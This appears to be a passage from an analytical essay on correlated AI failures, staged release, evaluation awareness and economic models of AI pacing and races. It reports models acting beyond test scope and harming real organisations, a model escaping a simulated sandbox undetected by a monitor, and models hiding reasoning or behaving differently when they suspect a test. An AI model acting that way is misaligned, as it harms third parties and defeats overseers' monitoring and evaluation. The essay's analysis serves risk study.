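The number of choices also matters, because luck can average out within a lifetime. Even at a correlation of 1, the two strategies do about equally well with five independent choices per lifetime, and the risky one does better with ten. In the simulations, risk-taking evolved where luck was less shared between organisms and where they made more choices before selection acted.

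A fault that depends on one customer's unusual software is unlikely to affect an AI developer's other customers. A fault in the model's weights can affect all of them at once, so adding customers doesn't spread the risk, just as adding plants to a dry field doesn't protect the crop from drought. A developer with many small, unrelated problems therefore has little reason to give up average gain for steadiness, at least if the problems stay small. A developer whose customers all depend on the same weights has more reason to do so. Developers can't tell which kind of fault they have from the number of users.

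### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, gives some reason to doubt that running several models would protect a developer from bad outcomes that affect many users at once. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that firms can be worse off when they all use one algorithm to choose whom to hire. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues considered the applicants, who might be rejected everywhere for the same reason, and studied whether models that share components, such as training data, tend to produce the same outcomes.

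Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the available models are. They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer, so that models wouldn't count as similar just because both are good.

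In the smaller collection, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the larger collection, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

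Models from the same company, or built on the same base architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The study's regression puts that figure at about 74 percent when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer that picks the two best models on the market may therefore be picking two of the most similar in their errors.

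Putting this 60 percent into the variance formula as r = 0.6 would be a mistake. It is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and chance alone would make them agree a third of the time. It also leaves out how often both are wrong on the same question, which could be rare even if they always agreed when it happened.

A third dataset comes closer to measuring r. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and subtracted human ratings to get each model's error. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, the average error of ten models would have 69 percent of the variance of one model's error. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because any quirk in the human ratings affects every model's measured error and so raises the correlation. Bad résumé ratings are also very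 different from the kind of failure that would ruin a developer.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, about 20 percent got none, the rate expected if only five or six firms ranked applicants independently. Some of this overlap in rejections is harmless, since good judges should agree about an applicant who doesn't fit the job. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which monoculture leaves applicants better off on average, because those who get offers have more firms to choose from.

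Kim and colleagues describe compatible results from two other teams at about the same time. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do. All of this work is from 2025, so it covers none of the leading models of late 2026. If errors still become more similar as accuracy rises, the newest models share more errors than the ones in these studies, but that would have to be measured.

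Shared errors also weaken a developer's checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from its own company or family. Suppose a model makes a harmful error in 1 of every 100 tasks, and an AI monitor misses a tenth of those errors. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of error, an average of one harmful error gets through in every 1,000 tasks. If the monitor instead misses the 60 percent of errors that it would also make, plus a tenth of the rest, more than six get through.

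### One mistake at several developers

In the summer of 2026, developers began to disclose that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

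The testing firm Irregular built all four tests. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, adds Google to the list. Irregular had told the companies in late July, but they disclosed their cases separately, Google last. All four cases involved the same faulty setup, but the separate disclosures would have made them look like independent failures to anyone following the news.

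The setup cannot be the whole explanation, because the models still had to act on the access they had. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected a separate test to the internet, to give the model the tools an attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Correcting Irregular's configuration would not have prevented those breaches.

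In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. This is better evidence of a shared tendency than the disclosures are, because the researchers chose the conditions and could include models that had never been in the news.

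The correlation r can't be estimated from these cases, because there are too few of them and an estimate requires pairs of outcomes, including uneventful ones. With ten pairs of ordinary measurements and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. Estimating the correlation between rare failures is much harder, since nearly every pair would consist of two tests in which nothing happened. The public record also leaves out an unknown number of tests. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients had the same problem.

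Even the failure rate depends on which transcripts one counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which makes the rate four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. Neither figure is the chance of an incident in a misconfigured security test, because most of the transcripts come from other situations.

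AISI's figure of nine runs out of 43, or 21 percent, comes from one model in one kind of test. If the correlation between runs was 0.3, the 43 runs carry about as much information as three independent runs.

### From one stage to the next

A staged release depends on some outcomes being correlated. If successive stages had independent results, the developer could learn nothing about the second stage from a clean first one. Staging works because early and later users get the same model with the same faults. The developer wants early users' experience to predict later users', but doesn't want failures to spread from one deployment to another. Several things can stop early results from predicting later ones without making failures any less shared.

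Early users can differ from later ones. Suppose 90 percent of the people in a trial are programmers, who encounter a certain fault 0.1 percent of the time, while everyone else encounters it 2 percent of the time. The fault rate in the trial will be 0.29 percent. If only 20 percent of the public are programmers, the rate in the full release will be 1.62 percent, more than five times as high. Extending the trial from 10,000 people to a million with the same mix of users would estimate the 0.29 percent more precisely but bring it no closer to the public rate. The developer can correct the estimate by weighting each group by its share of the public, provided that the trial includes every group.

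Attackers also learn, but the bet-hedging models contain no opponents, and the timing of a drought doesn't depend on how many seeds have germinated. Someone who finds a weakness in a model while 1 percent of users have it might gain more by keeping quiet until the model reaches everyone, when the attack would work against all of them at once. Nobody knows how often attackers wait like this, but their incentive to do so grows with each successful stage, and a lack of attacks in the early stages wouldn't show whether they were waiting.

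Models also change between releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, years of experience with earlier models could be a poor guide to the next one.

The checks between stages may weaken at the same time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers the monitors that developers use to stop an AI agent before it does harm. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. For models that AISI had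 tested earlier, the figure was below 15 percent.

The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so silent escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a developer that estimated this hazard from earlier models would have put it at less than a third of its actual level.

### When a model suspects a test

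Tests before release are useful only if the model behaves much the same way after release. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. ifeng also reports that OpenAI found its agents write down much less of their reasoning when they know a monitor is watching.

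A model can wonder whether it is in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so it is easy to read too much into the 96 percent figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more relevant measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

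Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. The usual worry is that a model will behave well when it suspects a test and worse when it doesn't. In AISI's incident, the suspicion seems to have contributed to the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the real people it was targeting were simulated. A model that too readily believes it is in a test may do things in the real world that it would otherwise refuse to do.

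Test recognition creates a common-mode failure, in which many tests miss misbehaviour for the same reason. Suppose a model recognises 96 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2 percent of other tasks. If a developer runs 500 tests, only about 20 can reveal misbehaviour, and the developer has a 33 percent chance of seeing any. If the model recognised none of the tests, the chance would be above 99.9 percent. Running more tests of the same kind raises the chance slowly, or not at all if the model recognises every one.

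The LessWrong forum essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The models were so aware of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

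### Reducing the correlation

A developer can make its results steadier by reducing the variance of each deployment, reducing the correlation between deployments, or adding more of them. If each deployment has variance v, the average of ten deployments with a correlation of 0.6 has a variance of 0.64v. Doubling the number of deployments lowers this to 0.62v, halving the correlation lowers it to 0.37v, and halving the variance of each deployment lowers it to 0.32v. When correlation is high, adding similar deployments is therefore the least effective of the three. No published measurement shows how far any of the other designs lowers correlation between AI releases, so what follows is inference.

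The most obvious way to reduce the correlation between outcomes, r, is to run models with different origins. This is diversified bet-hedging, and its value depends heavily on r. Suppose a developer's best model gives mean growth of 10 percent a period and an alternative gives 8 percent, both with a standard deviation of 30 percent. Long-run growth is roughly the mean minus half the variance, so the better model alone gives 5.5 percent. Splitting the business evenly gives about 6.8 percent if the two models' results are independent. If their correlation is 0.65, the split gives 5.3 percent, which is worse than using the better model alone.

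The second model also needs its own tests, safeguards and staff, and it increases the developer's risk of ruin if either model alone could cause it.

*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier theory that evolution favours varied offspring only when conditions vary more widely than a single type can tolerate, and otherwise favours making every individual alike. By analogy, if a developer has one good model that copes with nearly everything users do, diversifying would mostly add worse models.

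Keeping some users on an older version for a while is cheaper, but it protects only against faults that are new in the latest version.

A developer can also isolate deployments by giving each group of customers separate credentials, tools and data, so that an agent that goes wrong in one group cannot reach the others. The model's faults stay as correlated as before, but each does less damage. This is closer to Libby and Ratcliff's linked bacterial populations, whose strain survived because disasters struck each population separately. The drawbacks are that the developer must duplicate systems and that agents can do less, when customers often want an agent that works across a whole company.

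A developer can make early stages more representative by choosing its first users at random from each group it expects to serve, but it would lose the protection of vetting them. It could reduce the danger by limiting the tools these users get, although it would then learn less about the full product.

Testing involves a similar trade-off, because tighter internet access makes a test safer but less like the conditions a real attacker would have, and perhaps easier for a model to recognise. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest security tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published about two months after the institute disclosed the incident, says most testing could now resume.

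Developers could also use different testing firms. If four developers share one firm that has a 5 percent chance of a serious configuration error in a given year, there is a 5 percent chance that all four are exposed. If each uses a different firm with the same error rate, the chance that all four are exposed in the same year is close to zero, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 19 percent. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 a year in both cases. Using separate firms would mean hiring more people who can run such tests and letting more outsiders handle dangerous models before release.

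## Do economic models of AI pacing favour slower release, and why?

Economic models of AI pacing favour slower release when mistakes are irreversible and time either makes the technology safer or reveals whether it is dangerous. None of these conclusions depends on a preference for steady results. But when developers compete, one that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer.

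Four models cover different decisions. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) is about how a regulator should restrain a firm that is too eager to expand a new technology. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is about whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) covers businesses that adopt AI rather than the developers that release it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two rivals.

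| Model | Who decides | What is irreversible | What changes with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A regulator sets a limit, and a firm chooses its speed within it | Expanding the technology | Evidence about whether it is harmful |
| Gan | A regulator sets rules for one AI lab | Losing human control over AI | The lab's knowledge of how to make AI safe |
| Tewari | A business that might adopt AI | The cost of installing it | How good AI becomes, and how well the business can use it |
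| Tan | Two rivals, which may be states or companies | Deploying a dominant AI system | The chance that the system is safe |

### The value of finding out first

Suppose a new AI technology has a 70 percent chance of benefiting society by 10 units a year and a 30 percent chance of harming it by 20 units a year. It will last for 10 years, and nobody can take it back from people who already have it. Society could release it now, or wait a year in the hope of learning which kind it is:

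| Policy | Result if good (70%) | Result if harmful (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | +100 | −200 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then release only if good | +90 | 0 | 63 |
| Release to a tenth of users, then to everyone only if good | +91 | −20 | 57.7 |

Waiting avoids an expected loss of 60 units and gives up an expected gain of 7. It also makes the results vary less, but only because it removes the harmful case, and the averages in the table don't count lower variance as a separate benefit.

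Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting, and it depends on both learning and irreversibility. If society learned nothing during the year, releasing the technology afterwards would be worth 9 units on average, slightly less than releasing it now. If society could withdraw a harmful technology after a year, releasing it to everyone at once would be worth 64 units, slightly more than waiting. If people could learn about the technology only by using it, the small release would be the best choice.

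Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning about a technology both by waiting and by using it, and for effects that appear only when many people have used it for long enough. Their solution is a speed limit that changes with the evidence. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in control, given what it knows so far, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm may go more slowly without penalty.

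They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. Some other rules offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later have reason to change them.

The proof assumes that the firm is at least as eager to release as society is, because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm. Suppose the firm gets the full benefit but bears only a tenth of any harm. Releasing the technology now is worth 64 units to the firm and waiting is worth 63, so it releases at once, and society loses 53 units on average. If the regulator set the limit at zero for the first year, the firm would have to wait. If a firm like this chose to go more slowly than the limit allowed, it would do so because it expected to gain from waiting, and society would gain too.

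Such a firm also benefits from variance. If society has a 50% chance each of gaining or losing 10 units, the gamble is worth nothing to society on average, but 4.5 units to the firm. Limited liability has a similar effect on a company's owners.

The result supports a speed limit set at the pace the regulator would choose, which may be fast when the evidence is favourable. Such a limit would not speed up a firm that is too cautious because it would bear most of the risk of a release and receive little of the benefit.

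### Turning time into safety

Waiting is worth more if someone uses the time to make the technology safer. In Gan's model, an AI lab divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. The monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of human control is

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

where S is the lab's safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

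The regulator wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling. It also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than a set number of months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. It has to set the rules before it knows how much safety a month of research produces.

Gan's illustrative numbers follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan calls them "judgments, not estimates". In this scenario, a lab going at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way.

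Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so the lab would have to halve it almost six times. If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about three months, and the work would take at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so the regulator cannot keep its promises on both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

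Gan's main solution is for the lab to do nothing but safety research for up to a year, and then follow its original development path that much later. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so it can repeat the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend more on safety. The scenario gives these results:

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years |
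|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% of that assumed | 8% | 13% |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power on safety | As assumed | 8% | 4% |

The five-year figures understate the early loss, because customers get no service at all for two and a half years under the 12-month policy.

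The ceiling itself offers little protection. If the hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The figures in the table are low because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

Many people also put the risk far below 75 percent, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent, the 12-month policy could reduce it by at most 5 percentage points, and customers would still lose 13 percent of their services.

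Slowing down helps in this model because safety research lowers the hazard and what the lab learns from early models continues to make later ones safer. If half of that knowledge lost its value as models became more capable, even the 12-month policy would need more productive safety research than the scenario assumes to deliver both promised benefits.

### Businesses that wait for better AI

Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, considers a business that can install AI now, run a small pilot, or wait a year. The business cannot recover the cost of installation, and a system it installs now may benefit from only some of the next year's improvements.

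Suppose installation costs $2.5 million and today's AI would earn the business $1 million a year. Next year's AI would earn $2.5 million on average, but a system installed now would capture only half of the improvement. A pilot costs $300,000 and teaches the business enough to earn 20 percent more from AI next year. The total profit over the two years, on average, is:

| Choice | Next year's AI earns $2.5 million for certain | Next year's AI earns $1 million or $4 million, equally likely |
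|---|---|---|
| Install now | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Pilot, then decide | $200,000 | $850,000 |
| Wait, then decide | $0 | $750,000 |

Uncertainty about next year's AI makes the pilot and waiting much more valuable, even though the AI's average quality is the same, because a business that hasn't yet committed can install the AI if it turns out well and decline it otherwise. Minimising volatility would miss this benefit, since greater variance is what makes the choice worth keeping open here.

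Faster progress can also be a reason to wait. Suppose next year's AI becomes worth another $100,000 to the business whatever else happens. If the business has already installed a system that captures 20 percent of improvements, it gains $20,000. If it has waited and has a 50 percent chance of installing AI next year, it gains $50,000 on average. This reason disappears if the business can easily switch its system to newer models.

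Tewari's argument for waiting is weaker for an AI developer, because most of a model's cost comes before its release, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it later. The argument for a pilot applies better, because a small release can also teach the developer something at limited cost. Publishing a model's weights is closer to installation, since the developer can't take them back.

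### The case for speed

The harm from delay depends partly on whether the benefits are lost or only postponed. Tan describes the gains lost by waiting as recoverable and finite, unlike global ruin. That is true of most lost revenue, but someone who dies before a new treatment arrives never benefits from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, cites the promise of such treatments as a reason he joined the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower development but rejects a pause, partly because the benefits are so large.

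Some knowledge also comes only from building and using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature. In their view, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and continued development had taught people a great deal. They published this version of their paper in June 2026, before developers disclosed that summer's break-ins by AI models, so their argument is fair about 2023 but weaker evidence about what to do now.

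Waiting can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's model, a slower lab still makes every dangerous advance and spends longer running a dangerous model at each stage. In the illustrative scenario, a lab that stretched the 18 months to 30 by cutting its development research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A complete pause works differently, since the lab's computing power keeps growing during it. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the early models are fairly safe to run and the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. These figures assume that a faster advance is no more dangerous than a slow one, but critics of pauses worry that a sudden burst of progress afterwards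 would be especially hard to control.

In Gan's scenario, a lab gains little by delaying its pause until stronger models are available, even though they might make safety research more productive. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. But the lab in the scenario should still pause at the start even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best time moves to month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also loses its value. The later pause then reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

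### A race with one prize

Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline, but a real rival can respond. In Tan's model, two rivals are close to building an AI that would dominate every field. Whoever deploys it first pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. If the AI is unsafe, both rivals suffer a loss D. The average payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

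follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI is 90 percent likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing. If a catastrophe would cost each rival 1,000, the leader's average payoff is −20 and the follower's is −100. If it would cost each rival 2,000, the payoffs fall to −120 and −200, but leading is still better by 80. So each rival would rather deploy first, although neither would deploy without a rival. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

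With the smaller loss, someone deciding for both rivals would wait until the prize was worth at least 233. Someone who also counted harm to everyone else would wait for a larger prize.

A loss that falls only on the leader affects the choice between leading and following. In the example, the prospect of a private loss of more than 800 would make following the better choice, while doubling the shared loss would not change the decision. But the threat of an 800-unit penalty would not fully deter the owners of a company worth 500, because limited liability caps their loss at 500.

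Tan suggests making the leader put down a deposit before deployment and forfeit it if the AI has no independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the loss each rival would suffer in a catastrophe for the leader to choose as someone deciding for both rivals would. Tan concedes that nobody could put down that much against global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some dangerous releases. Sharing the prize would also help, though in the example the follower would need about 48 percent of it.

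The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if following does nothing to reduce the danger. Suppose the rival is several months behind and would use the time to make its AI 95 percent safe. With a shared loss of 2,000, following then has an average payoff of −100, which is better than the leader's −120, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan reports a more hopeful result from another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, rivals who can still choose whether to start a race can settle on mutual restraint if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain.

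The race can get worse when each rival believes its own AI is safer than the other's. If each thinks its own AI is 90 percent likely to be safe and the other's 80 percent, a shared loss of 1,000 from unsafe AI raises the perceived advantage of leading from 80 to 180, and a larger loss would raise it further. Tan thinks AI leaders already reason this way and cites Amodei as an example. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the company aims to set an example that competition for staff and customers will push others to follow, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

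### When a contest rewards gambles

Tan's model explains why rivals rush to deploy, but not why they might prefer high variance, since volatility doesn't affect when they deploy. However, a contest that rewards only the leader can also favour high variance, because a contestant gains from doing much better than expected and loses no more by finishing last than by finishing second.

Suppose the leading developer's next model will score 100 on some measure of quality. A developer that is behind can follow a careful plan that reliably scores 95, or a rushed one that averages 90 with a standard deviation of 20. The careful plan never beats the leader, while the rushed plan, despite its lower average, does so 31 percent of the time if its results are normally distributed.

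A crowded field has a similar effect. If ten developers draw their results from the same normal distribution, each has a 10 percent chance of producing the best model. If one doubled its standard deviation but kept the same average, its chance would rise to about 24 percent. It would be equally likely to produce the worst model, but this contest has no extra penalty for finishing last.

With only two evenly matched developers, doubling the standard deviation would still leave each with a 50 percent chance of winning. This fits Tal and Tran's contest between two lineages, in which a challenger could not beat log growth more than half the time. A developer with a clear lead has an incentive to reduce variance, because a bad result could let others catch up.

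Today's AI market is not winner-takes-all, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing even after its models seemed to fall behind. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to gamble if they came to believe that whoever built the next model first would stay ahead for good.

### The dispute over pacing in 2026

By late 2026, leaders of several AI companies were asking for rules that would slow all of their companies. Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. He argued that stopping altogether would not be feasible, and that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

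AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes the proposed speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. The wait would therefore delay AI research rather than the model's release to customers. The government could also have the power to block training or releases.

Anthropic started with a much shorter wait. Parekh reports that the company adopted its own 14-day limit and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors did not seem to expect the delay to seriously harm the company, though one morning's prices are weak evidence.

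OpenAI's leaders argued for shared checks that would require labs to prove their safety measures work before building smarter systems. Earlier in the autumn, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) had called on the labs to negotiate a common pacing framework that outsiders could verify, without waiting for governments to act. According to the letter, coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

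David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to both the warnings and the remedy. In September he said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher that set off the new calls for reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also said that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). When Amodei published his plan for a law, Sacks called it regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

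Others outside the administration were also suspicious of the companies' motives. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes Axios' view that AI developers "don't trust themselves, or each other", then suggests that they may simply want to block new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company winning the race. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, though that was the day before the other companies' calls for limits made the news.

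Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. But in Tan's model, a company that slows down alone against an equally advanced rival gives up the prize and still faces the catastrophe. A binding rule would remove that disadvantage among the developers it covers.

Such a rule is more likely to protect the largest companies through its fixed costs than through its waiting period. Suppose audits and evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year. That is less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but half the revenue of a competitor that earns $100 million. These costs could keep small firms out unless the law exempted them. The waiting period would probably have the opposite effect, because the developer with the best model loses the most by not using it for research.

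Verification could also help early in a race but fail near the end. Tan finds that a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to make its AI safe. But if the rival can see that the leader is about to finish, it may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with some sharing of the prize, which would give the loser less reason to do this. The published outlines of the pacing proposals contain little about prize sharing.

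Amodei's wait and OpenAI's checks also handle uncertainty about safety research in opposite ways. A fixed wait ends on schedule even if researchers have learned nothing, so the delay is predictable but the risk remains uncertain. Requiring proof of safety limits the risk but could make the delay very long. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a ceiling on risk delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In the same scenario, a rival catches up after only about a year.
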